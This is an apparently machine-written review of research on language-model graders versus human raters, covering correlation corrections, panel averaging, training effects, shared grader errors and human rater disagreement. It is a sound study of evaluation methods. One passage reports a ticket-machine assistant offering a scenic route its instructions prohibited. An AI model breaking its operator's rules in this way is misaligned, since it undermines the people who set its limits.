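Their more informative dataset contains 1,182 model-written answers in eight Indian languages to questions about health, finance and everyday life. Three people and five model graders (GPT-4, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) scored every answer on three criteria. Task quality is whether the answer meets the task's requirements, which a rater can check. Linguistic acceptability is whether it sounds natural to a native speaker, and hallucination is whether it contains unsupported content. Mukherjee and colleagues class the last two as subjective.

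The table gives the average correlation between two graders, between a grader and a person, and between two people.

| Criterion | Two graders | Grader and person | Two people | Grader–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |

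On linguistic acceptability, the graders agree with each other about as well as people do, with a correlation of about 0.36 within each group. If the graders were interchangeable with human raters, a grader and a person would agree about as well, but their correlation is 0.21.

All these correlations are low, partly because individual raters are noisy. A standard correction estimates what would happen if one averaged very many similar graders and very many similar people, so that individual quirks cancelled out:

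r = r_GH / √(r_GG × r_HH)

Here r_GH is the correlation between a grader and a person, r_GG between two graders, and r_HH between two people. The formula gives 0.207 / √(0.356 × 0.357) = 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, 0.67 for hallucinations, and 0.83 for task quality. If noise were the only difference between graders and people, all three would be 1. The graders' shared opinion is therefore related to the people's shared opinion but not identical to it.

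Examples from a second dataset, which contains answers to health questions, suggest that the graders tended to reward medical completeness, while people also cared whether the patient could afford the advice and whether the answer was reassuring.

### Comparing graders and people fairly

It is easy to make graders look better than this by accident. On task quality, the five graders correlate at 0.519 with the average of the three people's scores. Two people correlate with each other at only 0.474, so the graders seem to beat a human rater. But an average of three people is less noisy than one person, which makes it an easier target. The expected correlation with an average of k people is

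r_GH × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) r_HH))

For three people, this is 0.418 × √(3 / 1.948), or 0.519. Averaging the human scores thus accounts for the graders' whole apparent advantage.

Mukherjee and colleagues avoid the problem by holding out one of the three people and comparing both that person and each grader with the average of the other two. They repeat this for each person. Measured against the same target, the graders again do worse than the people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* likewise found that a matched human baseline removed graders' apparent lead over people.

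They report the results as angles. A grader's 1,182 scores, with their average subtracted from each, can be treated as an arrow in a space with 1,182 dimensions, and so can the human scores. The cosine of the angle between the two arrows is the Pearson correlation, so 0° means a perfect correlation and 90° means none.

For a single criterion, the angle adds no information to the correlation, but it shows what different remedies can do. Adding a constant to all of a grader's scores leaves the arrow unchanged, and multiplying them by a positive number changes only its length, so neither turns it towards the human arrow.

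### What averaging a panel achieves

Averaging several graders does change the arrow's direction, because it cancels quirks that the graders don't share. The table gives the angle to the average of two people, so smaller is better.

| Criterion | One grader | Two | Three | Five | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 71.2° | 69.4° | 67.6° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 69.1° | 67.2° | 65.5° | 63.8° |
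| Task quality | 60.7° | 55.5° | 53.3° | 51.2° | 56.4° |

On task quality, the best single grader (55.3°) does better than one person, and so do two graders together. On the other criteria, even five graders together do worse than one person.

Mukherjee and colleagues also estimate that no number of similar graders would match one person, because the angles would level off at 66.5° and 64.6°. This estimate is probably too pessimistic. They assume that each additional grader helps about 0.6 times as much as the previous one, but the benefits of averaging shrink more slowly than that. Fitting the usual formula for averages to the same angles gives limits of about 64° for linguistic acceptability and 62° for hallucinations, so a very large panel might match one person.

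It would still fall far short of the average of very many human raters, which would be at about 43° on both criteria by the same formula. Averaging removes what is specific to each grader but keeps what the graders share, including any mistakes.

Choosing graders from different companies may not help much. In the health data, the three most similar pairs of graders all came from different companies, and the closest pair was a Qwen3 model and GPT-4o. Rao and Callison-Burch found that a panel's median verdict was never significantly more accurate than the verdict of its best member.

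### What examples and training changed

Mukherjee and colleagues tested remedies on the health data, where graders rated answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They tried three methods on three open models (Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse): scored examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on human scores, and further training on human preferences between pairs of answers. They tried two combinations of training and examples only on Sarvam-M. Spread is the standard deviation of the grader's scores divided by that of the human scores.

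| Version | Models | Spread | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.32 | 0.081 |
| Examples in the prompt | 3 | 0.62 | 0.122 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 1.07 | 0.129 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained on preferences | 3 | 1.08 | 0.132 |
| Fine-tuned with examples in the training prompts | 1 | 0.65 | 0.177 |
| Trained, with examples in the grading prompt | 1 | 0.63 | 0.184 |

The original models' scores had less than a third of the spread of human scores. Fine-tuning more than tripled that spread, which makes the scores look much more human, but their correlation with human scores rose by only about 0.05.

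The last two rows look better than they should because Sarvam-M started at 0.106, above the three-model average. Adding examples to its prompt, without any training, also raised that figure to 0.184. Training did have one advantage that doesn't show in the overall figure, which is that both combined versions improved on all four criteria, while examples alone left completeness unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues split the change that training made to each model's scores into three parts. One part stretches the original scores, another moves them towards the human scores, and the remainder does neither. Measured by squared size, the movement towards human scores was never more than 3.5% of the total. Stretching made up 17 to 30% for Sarvam-M and Gemma, and the remainder was at least 67% in every case. Training therefore changed the scores a great deal, but mostly in ways unrelated to human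 judgement.

Score calibration did even less. With 160 human-scored answers, fitting a straight line for each criterion changed the correlation from 0.136 to 0.144 for a trained Sarvam-M and from 0.154 to 0.150 for a trained Gemma. With 20 answers, it lowered both correlations.

These results are weaker evidence than the three correlations. The health data combine ratings from 15 people without recording who gave which, so nobody can calculate how well those people agreed. If they agreed very little, no grader could have correlated well with their ratings, and a grader could not have learned much from training on similar ratings. The data with three known raters per answer would have been a better test, but the study did not test trained graders on them. On essays, where human scores are more reliable, Hong and colleagues' checklist and fitted weights brought graders much closer to human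 scores.

### Verdicts that follow the wording

Graders could also agree because they react to the criterion more than to the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, a classifier predicted verdicts without seeing the answers. On medical criteria, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on "met" and "unmet" verdicts) was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

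To check whether this only reflected how hard the criteria were to meet, Bagaria and colleagues also changed the answers. For each of 493 criteria, they had a model write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it, then checked by hand that the answers differed in this way. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B, judged both answers correctly in only 38% of pairs. It gave both the same verdict in 44% and reversed the verdicts in 18%.

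They also kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as they expected for 17% of answers from one chatbot and 32% from another. This second test is less convincing because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics fails both "recommends antibiotics" and "advises against antibiotics". In most of the pairs, the grader marked both versions of the criterion as unmet.

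Two graders that relied on the wording in the same way would agree without either reading the answer carefully. It is unclear whether this happens in practice, because the experiment used only one small grader from 2024, and newer models may read more closely.

### Errors in common

Rao and Callison-Burch looked for shared mistakes among their three language models and Jev, the cheaper classifier that returns probabilities instead of written reasoning. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa for these four graders on the seven datasets with graded scales. The last column compares each person with the average of the other people.

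| Dataset | Two graders | Grader and human label | One person and the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot replies | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies about a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
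| Replies in a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The graders agree with each other more than with the human labels in every case, but this alone doesn't show that they share blind spots, because noisy human labels would produce the same pattern. On four datasets, the graders match the human labels better than one person matches the others. This comparison slightly favours the graders, because they are compared with an average that includes one more rating.

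The mistakes themselves are better evidence. For each dataset, Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors and checked how the three language models had answered. Of the models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) matched Jev's wrong answer. If the models and Jev had shared only general tendencies on each criterion, such as harshness, about 50% would have matched. With a different classifier, Perplexity's Decider, 87% matched, compared with an expected 48%.

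Where a dataset had several human ratings per item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items on which the human raters disagreed. On those items, all the graders may have sided with a minority of the raters, so "error" may be too strong a word. But the graders also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

One possible cause is that the original raters followed conventions missing from the rubric given to the graders. On the essays, 36% of the human labels were in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models each put at most 4.2% there. All four were harsh in the same way, perhaps because they weren't told how good a learner's essay must be to earn a 5. The models that settled on the same middle band in the Thai bar exam had also all filled a gap in the same way.

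### Full marks for nearly everything

A change in the prompt can greatly raise agreement without improving accuracy. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied six graders that checked how AI agents use software tools. To update a customer's contract, for example, an agent must choose the right tools, give them the right inputs and call them in the right order. The graders scored four aspects of each plan 0, 0.5 or 1, sometimes with a correct plan for reference.

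| | With the correct plan | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders give the same score | 79.1% | 92.6% |
| Cohen's kappa between graders | 0.419 | 0.559 |
| Match with a program's scores | 85.2% | 85.2% |

The last row averages the published results over all six graders, five agents and three difficulty levels. The program compares each plan with the correct one by fixed rules, and its verdicts matched a human annotator's 92.7% of the time in a check of 120 tasks. Removing the correct plan raised agreement between graders by 13.5 percentage points but left their average accuracy unchanged. Kappa also rose, so correcting for chance agreement does not reveal that accuracy failed to improve.

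Verma and colleagues attribute the high agreement to the prompt without the correct plan, which told graders to give full marks by default and so led them to find fewer faults. Changing the default to 0.5 improved grading accuracy on hard tasks by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest agents, whose plans contained the most mistakes, and by at most 1 point for the other three. They do not report how much the graders agreed under the new default, which would have tested the explanation directly.

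Although the average was stable, having the correct plan made some graders more accurate and others less. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9, apparently because they penalised plans that reached the same result by a different route. Averaging the six graders did not help, with or without the correct plan. On hard tasks without it, the panel was 79.5% accurate and the best single grader was 79.8% accurate.

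### Polished but wrong

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) argues that graders often agree because they all reward formatting, fluency and a confident tone. In one example, a model wrote an investor pitch for a tutoring company in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 9.3. Neither score reflected China's 2021 ban on for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren.

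Song and colleagues then had each grader list relevant background knowledge and its own likely biases, and build a rubric from them before scoring. Claude's notes included the ban, and its score fell to 6.5. GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, and Gemini stayed at 9.9. The graders now disagreed sharply, but two of the three had identified the flaw.

Across 100 writing tasks, the procedure lowered the average correlation between graders from 0.64 to 0.43 for texts by one model and from 0.67 to 0.53 for texts by another. It raised agreement on educational and academic writing and slightly lowered it on literature. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that knowledge makes graders agree more in fields with settled standards and less where taste matters.

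They also found that when each grader wrote its own rubric from scratch, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.25. Giving all the graders the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) raised these to 0.54 and 0.70, even though each grader still wrote its own criteria under them. They conclude that about 62% of the graders' agreement is artificial because it comes from the rubric's shared structure.

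That conclusion seems too strong. Graders with different rubrics are answering different questions, so they ought to disagree, and a shared rubric is meant to give them the same question. The study also has no human scores, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show that the more knowledgeable verdicts were generally more accurate. The pitch is a convincing example of false consensus, but the fall in correlation could also be partly due to new errors from a longer and more complicated procedure.

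### Closer to which people?

How closely a grader matches human judgement can depend on which humans it is compared with. In SummEval, three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one grader, Qwen2.5-32B, with both groups and found an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers.

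A single crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But the experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the grader's did, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. A human panel, too, can agree internally while its scores barely correlate with another panel's.

Increasing the grader's size from half a billion to 32 billion parameters raised its correlation with experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. Narayanan suggests checking whether a panel's scores depend on which system wrote the text. The choice of system explained 18 to 34% of the variance in the experts' scores but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. There is therefore little reason to make a grader match the crowdworkers if the goal is to rank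 summarisation systems.

The result doesn't prove that expertise made the difference. The experts had two rounds and saw each other's scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated alone and only once.

### When agreement is a good sign

Agreement between graders is more trustworthy when people can check the answer. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two people agreed on whether an answer was correct with a kappa of 0.80, and individual graders agreed with those people about as closely, at 0.79 to 0.81. When two graders disagreed, the two people also disagreed 27% of the time, but when the graders agreed, the people disagreed only about 3% of the time. An evaluator could therefore catch many of the difficult cases by sending people only the riddles on which graders differ.

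This would not catch everything, because the graders shared about two-thirds of their errors. Kappas also differed between communities in ways the averages don't show, from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. In the Indian-language data, the gap between grader–grader and grader–human correlation was 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu.

*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of vague questions about images, reports high agreement both among four graders (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.867 on 250 answers) and with human judgement (a correlation of 0.82). Both figures may be somewhat inflated. The sample contained equal numbers of answers from each part of the score range, which tends to raise agreement statistics. The people also rated how appropriate a grader's verdicts were instead of scoring the answers independently, so they may have tended to accept any verdict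 that looked reasonable.

Consistent scores can be useful even when they differ from human ones. In Song and colleagues' experiment, graders' scores for individual texts had an average correlation of 0.72, but their rankings of 32 models correlated at 0.99, because averaging over 100 tasks cancelled most of the disagreement about single texts. The models were also easy to rank, since their average scores ran from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10. Four of the top five were within about 0.2 points of each other, and the overall correlation is weak evidence that graders can separate models that close.

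Agreement also makes it easier to replace a grader. A company that tracks its chatbot over several years will probably have to change graders when a provider retires a model. If the old and new graders give the same answers similar scores, the company can still compare results from before and after the change.

A bias that graders share doesn't distort comparisons over time as long as it affects every version equally. Suppose all the graders give an extra point to long answers. The extra point cancels out if two versions of the chatbot write answers of the same length. But if the newer version writes longer answers, its score rises even if people find it no better, and a second grader with the same bias will also score it higher. The company needs fresh human ratings most when a new version changes in a way that graders are known to reward.

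## How much would careful human graders disagree?

A grader can't fully agree with two people who sometimes disagree with each other. Suppose two physicians judge the same 100 answers and disagree about 22 of them. On each of those 22, a yes/no grader can agree with only one physician. Even if it agrees with both on the other 78, its average agreement with them can't exceed 89% (78 plus half of 22). The physicians agree with each other on only 78%, so a grader can agree with people more often than they agree among themselves.

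Agreement between graders has no such limit, because two graders can take the same side on all 22 disputed answers. On the Thai bar exam, for example, three models agreed with each other far more closely than three examiners did. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models rate social media comments for hate speech, which people often disagree about. The models reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 on the question about violence, although they seemed to need much stronger evidence than people did before endorsing that item.

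### What physicians disagree about

The largest study of human disagreement over a rubric for AI answers is *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), which analysed 60,896 yes/no verdicts from 186 physicians on 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged on one criterion. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", this implies an alpha of about 0.37. Han and Kim's five model graders had an alpha of 0.375 on a much smaller sample from the same benchmark, so models seem to apply these criteria about as consistently as physicians do.

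Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 15.8% of the variance in verdicts to some criteria being easier to meet than others, and 2.4% to some physicians grading more severely than others. They interpret the remaining 81.8% as physicians' differing reactions to particular cases, mixed with each physician's own inconsistency.

That interpretation overstates the disagreement. The model has no term for the case itself, so the 81.8% also includes differences between good and bad answers that the physicians agree about. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. For yes/no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the probability that two physicians differ, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement about particular cases therefore makes up about 60% of the total variance, and differences between answers make up most of the remaining 22 points of the 81.8%.

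Differences in severity account for only about 4% of the physicians' disagreement by the same arithmetic, compared with 42% for the twelve models in Sunkavalli's essay audit. The tasks are very different, but subtracting a constant from each physician's scores would barely reduce their disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict which cases physicians would disagree about. The criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variance, depending on the method. Medical specialty, answer length and the criterion's wording were little help either.

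These percentages understate how much the criteria matter. Whether two particular physicians disagree about one case is largely chance, so even knowing the exact odds would leave most of the variance unexplained. A share of 3.9%, the main estimate, means that a criterion's disagreement rate typically differs from the average by about eight percentage points. Physicians might therefore disagree in 15% of cases on one criterion and 31% on another, a large difference for anyone choosing which criterion to rewrite.

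In a separate exercise, physicians labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Uncertainty was reducible if it came from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, and irreducible if medicine itself had not settled the question.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
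| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more than usual when the medicine was unsettled, perhaps because they could agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. They disagreed twice as often when the conversation lacked information. This distinction explains only 3.4% of the variance, but if the disagreement rate in the bottom row fell to 13.2%, about 31% of all disagreements in the table would disappear. That assumes the missing information causes the extra disagreement, which the study can't prove.

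A rubric can resolve some of these cases even if the conversation can't change. If a parent asks for a drug dose without giving the child's weight, one physician may want the answer to ask for the weight first, and another may accept a dose per kilogram. The rubric's author could say which is acceptable, or accept both.

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural. The data don't establish this, because nobody gave the physicians clearer criteria, further training or a chance to discuss their verdicts. Only two physicians judged each case in 94.1% of the cases, and no physician judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from physicians who would judge the same case differently a second time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy twice repeated a diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells)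 only 53% of the time.

### When graders seem to beat people

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* tests how much language-model graders' apparent lead over people depends on how the two are compared. Its data come from software engineering, where researchers usually compare a model grader with the median of several human ratings.

In one dataset, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. When the study compared each student with the median of the other eight, the students' alpha was 0.40. Mistral Large's alpha with the median of all nine was 0.28, but the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing the model's 0.28 with the students' alpha with each other, which was 0.23, would favor the model unfairly because a median is easier to agree with than individual raters are.

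Sorting items by how much people agreed changes the results again. Six people rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, explained the reason for a change. The table shows alpha for each comparison.

| Messages | Humans with each other | One human with the others' median | GPT-4 with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Same score from all six people (85) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
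| Scores at most one point apart (115) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Scores two or more points apart (200) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

GPT-4 leads only on the messages that people disputed. Most of that lead disappears in the fairer comparison, and the remaining 0.06 is not significant. GPT-4's low alpha on the unanimous messages is partly due to their lopsided scores. Huynh and colleagues found the opposite pattern on instruction following, where GPT-4o agreed with experts most when the experts were unanimous.

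Selecting disputed items also skews comparisons between the original raters and a new one. If an evaluator picks a code summary because three people gave it 1, 3 and 5, those three are certain to look unreliable on it, while a new rater who gives a middling score will be close to their median. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the median, while the human raters' alpha was about zero.

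The study tested whether this reflected skill by putting a human in the model's place. It held out one rater and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. The held-out human "beat" the other two by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python.

Human disagreement doesn't explain all of the differences between the model graders and people. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older graders. Where all three people gave a code summary the same score for its content, these newer models reached alphas of only 0.52 to 0.68. Some of that unanimity was luck, but its effect can be checked on the commit messages. For messages that five people scored the same on explaining the reason for a change, the sixth person's alpha with those five was 0.76, and GPT-4's was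 still significantly lower.

*MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026), a test of language models as ticket-machine assistants, gives a small example of how much the choice of human grader matters. Hendriks and a second person each scored 100 pairs of a response and a criterion as 0, 1 or 2. Automated scores, mostly from Claude Haiku 4.5, had a weighted kappa of 0.53 with Hendriks's scores, but the two people had a kappa of only 0.25 with each other.

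The grader agrees with the first person more than the two people agree with each other, but its kappa with the second person is only 0.02. Its average kappa with the two people is about 0.28, almost the same as their kappa with each other. The kappas involving the second person are unreliable because that person gave 89 of the 100 pairs the top score. Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected statistic that is less sensitive to lopsided scores, is between 0.81 and 0.89 for every pairing.

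The clearest dispute in the set was between the grader and the two people, over three cases where the assistant offered a scenic route that its instructions prohibited. The grader marked it down for breaking the rule, while both people gave it credit for a valid route to the right station. The criterion was the safety of the response, and Hendriks attributes the disagreement to whether safety means obeying the rule or serving the passenger.

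### Are the same items hard for both?

If people and models struggled with the same items, evaluators could use disagreement among graders to decide which items need human attention. This worked for the riddles in *CulturalRiddles*, but it may not work for summaries. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared SummEval's eight human raters with 17 small open-weight models.

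They fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, to each group separately. It predicts how likely a rater is to give one score rather than the score just below it:

log-odds of the higher score = summary's quality − rater's severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for that score

The difficulty term reflects how hard it is to score well on a criterion, and the threshold, how hard it is to reach a given point on the scale. Cong and colleagues then measured how far the actual scores fell from the model's predictions. They call the average gap for a summary on one criterion its "residual hardness".

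People and models agreed moderately about which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37) but very little about which judgements were difficult (0.15, or 0.09 by rank). Restricting the comparison to better raters, the three human experts and the seven largest models, raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69 but left the one for difficulty at 0.09.

Models and people also had trouble with different criteria. If a judgement counts as hard when its gap is above its group's median, then 75% of consistency judgements were hard for models and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Consistency requires checking each claim against the source article, which small models may do badly. Coherence depends more on a reader's sense of how well the parts of a text fit together.

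But a large gap doesn't always mean that raters disagreed. The Rasch model gives each summary a single quality value for all four criteria. If every rater gives a well-written but factually wrong summary 5 for fluency and 1 for consistency, the model will predict both scores badly, and both judgements will count as hard. Averages of three or eight gaps are also noisy, which lowers any correlation between them. The result is still a good reason to have people check a random sample of the items on which graders agree, particularly when the graders are small models.

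### What training achieves with people

Exam boards have spent decades trying to make human raters agree, and Norway's attempt has been unusually long. Its government dropped a national writing test in 2006 after reviewers found teachers' scores too unreliable. In 2010 it commissioned a permanent panel of teachers to rate a new test. At regular workshops of two or three days, the teachers studied the rating scales and a set of annotated sample texts, and scored student texts in pairs with changing partners.

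Skar and Jølle (2017), in *Teachers as raters*, asked eight randomly chosen panel members, who had served for two to five years, to score the same 50 texts on six scales. The reliability of a single rater was 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the panel in its first year. The true gain is probably smaller, because the earlier statistic counted differences in severity as error and the later one did not. The two figures also come from different teachers. The eight gave the same score only 44.7% of the time, and the harshest and most lenient were almost half a point apart on a scale of 0 to 5.

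Interviews suggest why training did not improve agreement more. One teacher scored the official sample texts before looking at their marks and sometimes found a difference of two points. Another did not always follow the samples because some were marked more leniently than he would have marked them. These teachers knew the shared standard but sometimes preferred their own. Averaging all eight teachers' scores raised the reliability to 0.93 but did not make the individual teachers agree more.

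Other studies find much larger gains. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, which assessed how well trainee doctors teach, training raised reliability between raters from 0.04 to 0.64. Davis (2014) found that training improved agreement among raters of spoken English, but experienced teachers had already performed at a normal professional standard without training or the rubric, perhaps because they had heard example responses. Training probably helps most when raters start without a shared idea of the scale. It rarely makes them interchangeable. Eckes, reviewing research on language tests, reports differences in how severely raters graded that remained after training and lasted for three years.

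England's exam boards also monitor examiners continuously, by secretly mixing answers that senior examiners have already marked into each examiner's work. They can retrain or stop an examiner who strays too far from the senior examiners' "definitive" marks. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, uses 16.4 million such comparisons and double markings to estimate a student's chance of receiving the grade that the definitive marks would give. That chance ranged from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. The chance of being within one grade was above 95% in every subject.

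### Error or legitimate difference?

One can treat the disagreement that remains after training as error, which better training or a better rubric should remove. Or one can treat it as legitimate difference, which the evaluator should record. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, has evidence for both views. Morin, Black and colleagues, in *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, had experienced examiners discuss 120 exam answers, most of which had received conflicting marks, and sorted the causes into four types:

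- Procedural error: the examiner applied the mark scheme wrongly.
- Attentional error: the examiner misread or overlooked something.
- Inferential uncertainty: the answer doesn't make clear what the student meant.
- Definitional uncertainty: the mark scheme doesn't settle what the answer is worth.

Disagreement over a single answer could have several causes. In biology, 21 of the 64 answers involved a clear misuse of the mark scheme, which training or checking could correct. In English, 46 of the 56 involved definitional uncertainty, usually because an answer was strong in some respects and weak in others. The researchers chose difficult answers, so these proportions don't apply to ordinary marking.

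Adjudication, in which someone settles a disputed mark, can produce agreement without resolving the difference. In the English meetings, the principal examiner had the final say, and other senior examiners were often reluctant to admit they had given a different mark. Examiners who could see an earlier mark also tended to keep it, even when colleagues marking the same answer blind were consistently harsher or more lenient. A single adjudicated label may therefore reflect deference as well as careful judgement.

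How to revise a rubric depends on which of the two views is right. If the disagreement is error, the rubric's author should keep clarifying the criteria and adding examples, and rising agreement is a sign of progress. If the disagreement is legitimate, a rewrite that raises agreement may only have ruled out a reasonable reading. The evaluator should then keep each person's score and accept any grader's score within the range people can defend. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) tested a similar rule for appeals, which keeps the original mark if the second is within a tolerance such as three marks, so that one legitimate mark doesn't replace another.

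To find out which kind of disagreement a rubric produces, an evaluator can have people score a sample independently, then show them each other's reasons without names or seniority. A rater who overlooked a sentence will usually withdraw the score. If both raters stand by their scores and can justify them from the rubric, more training will not show which score is right.
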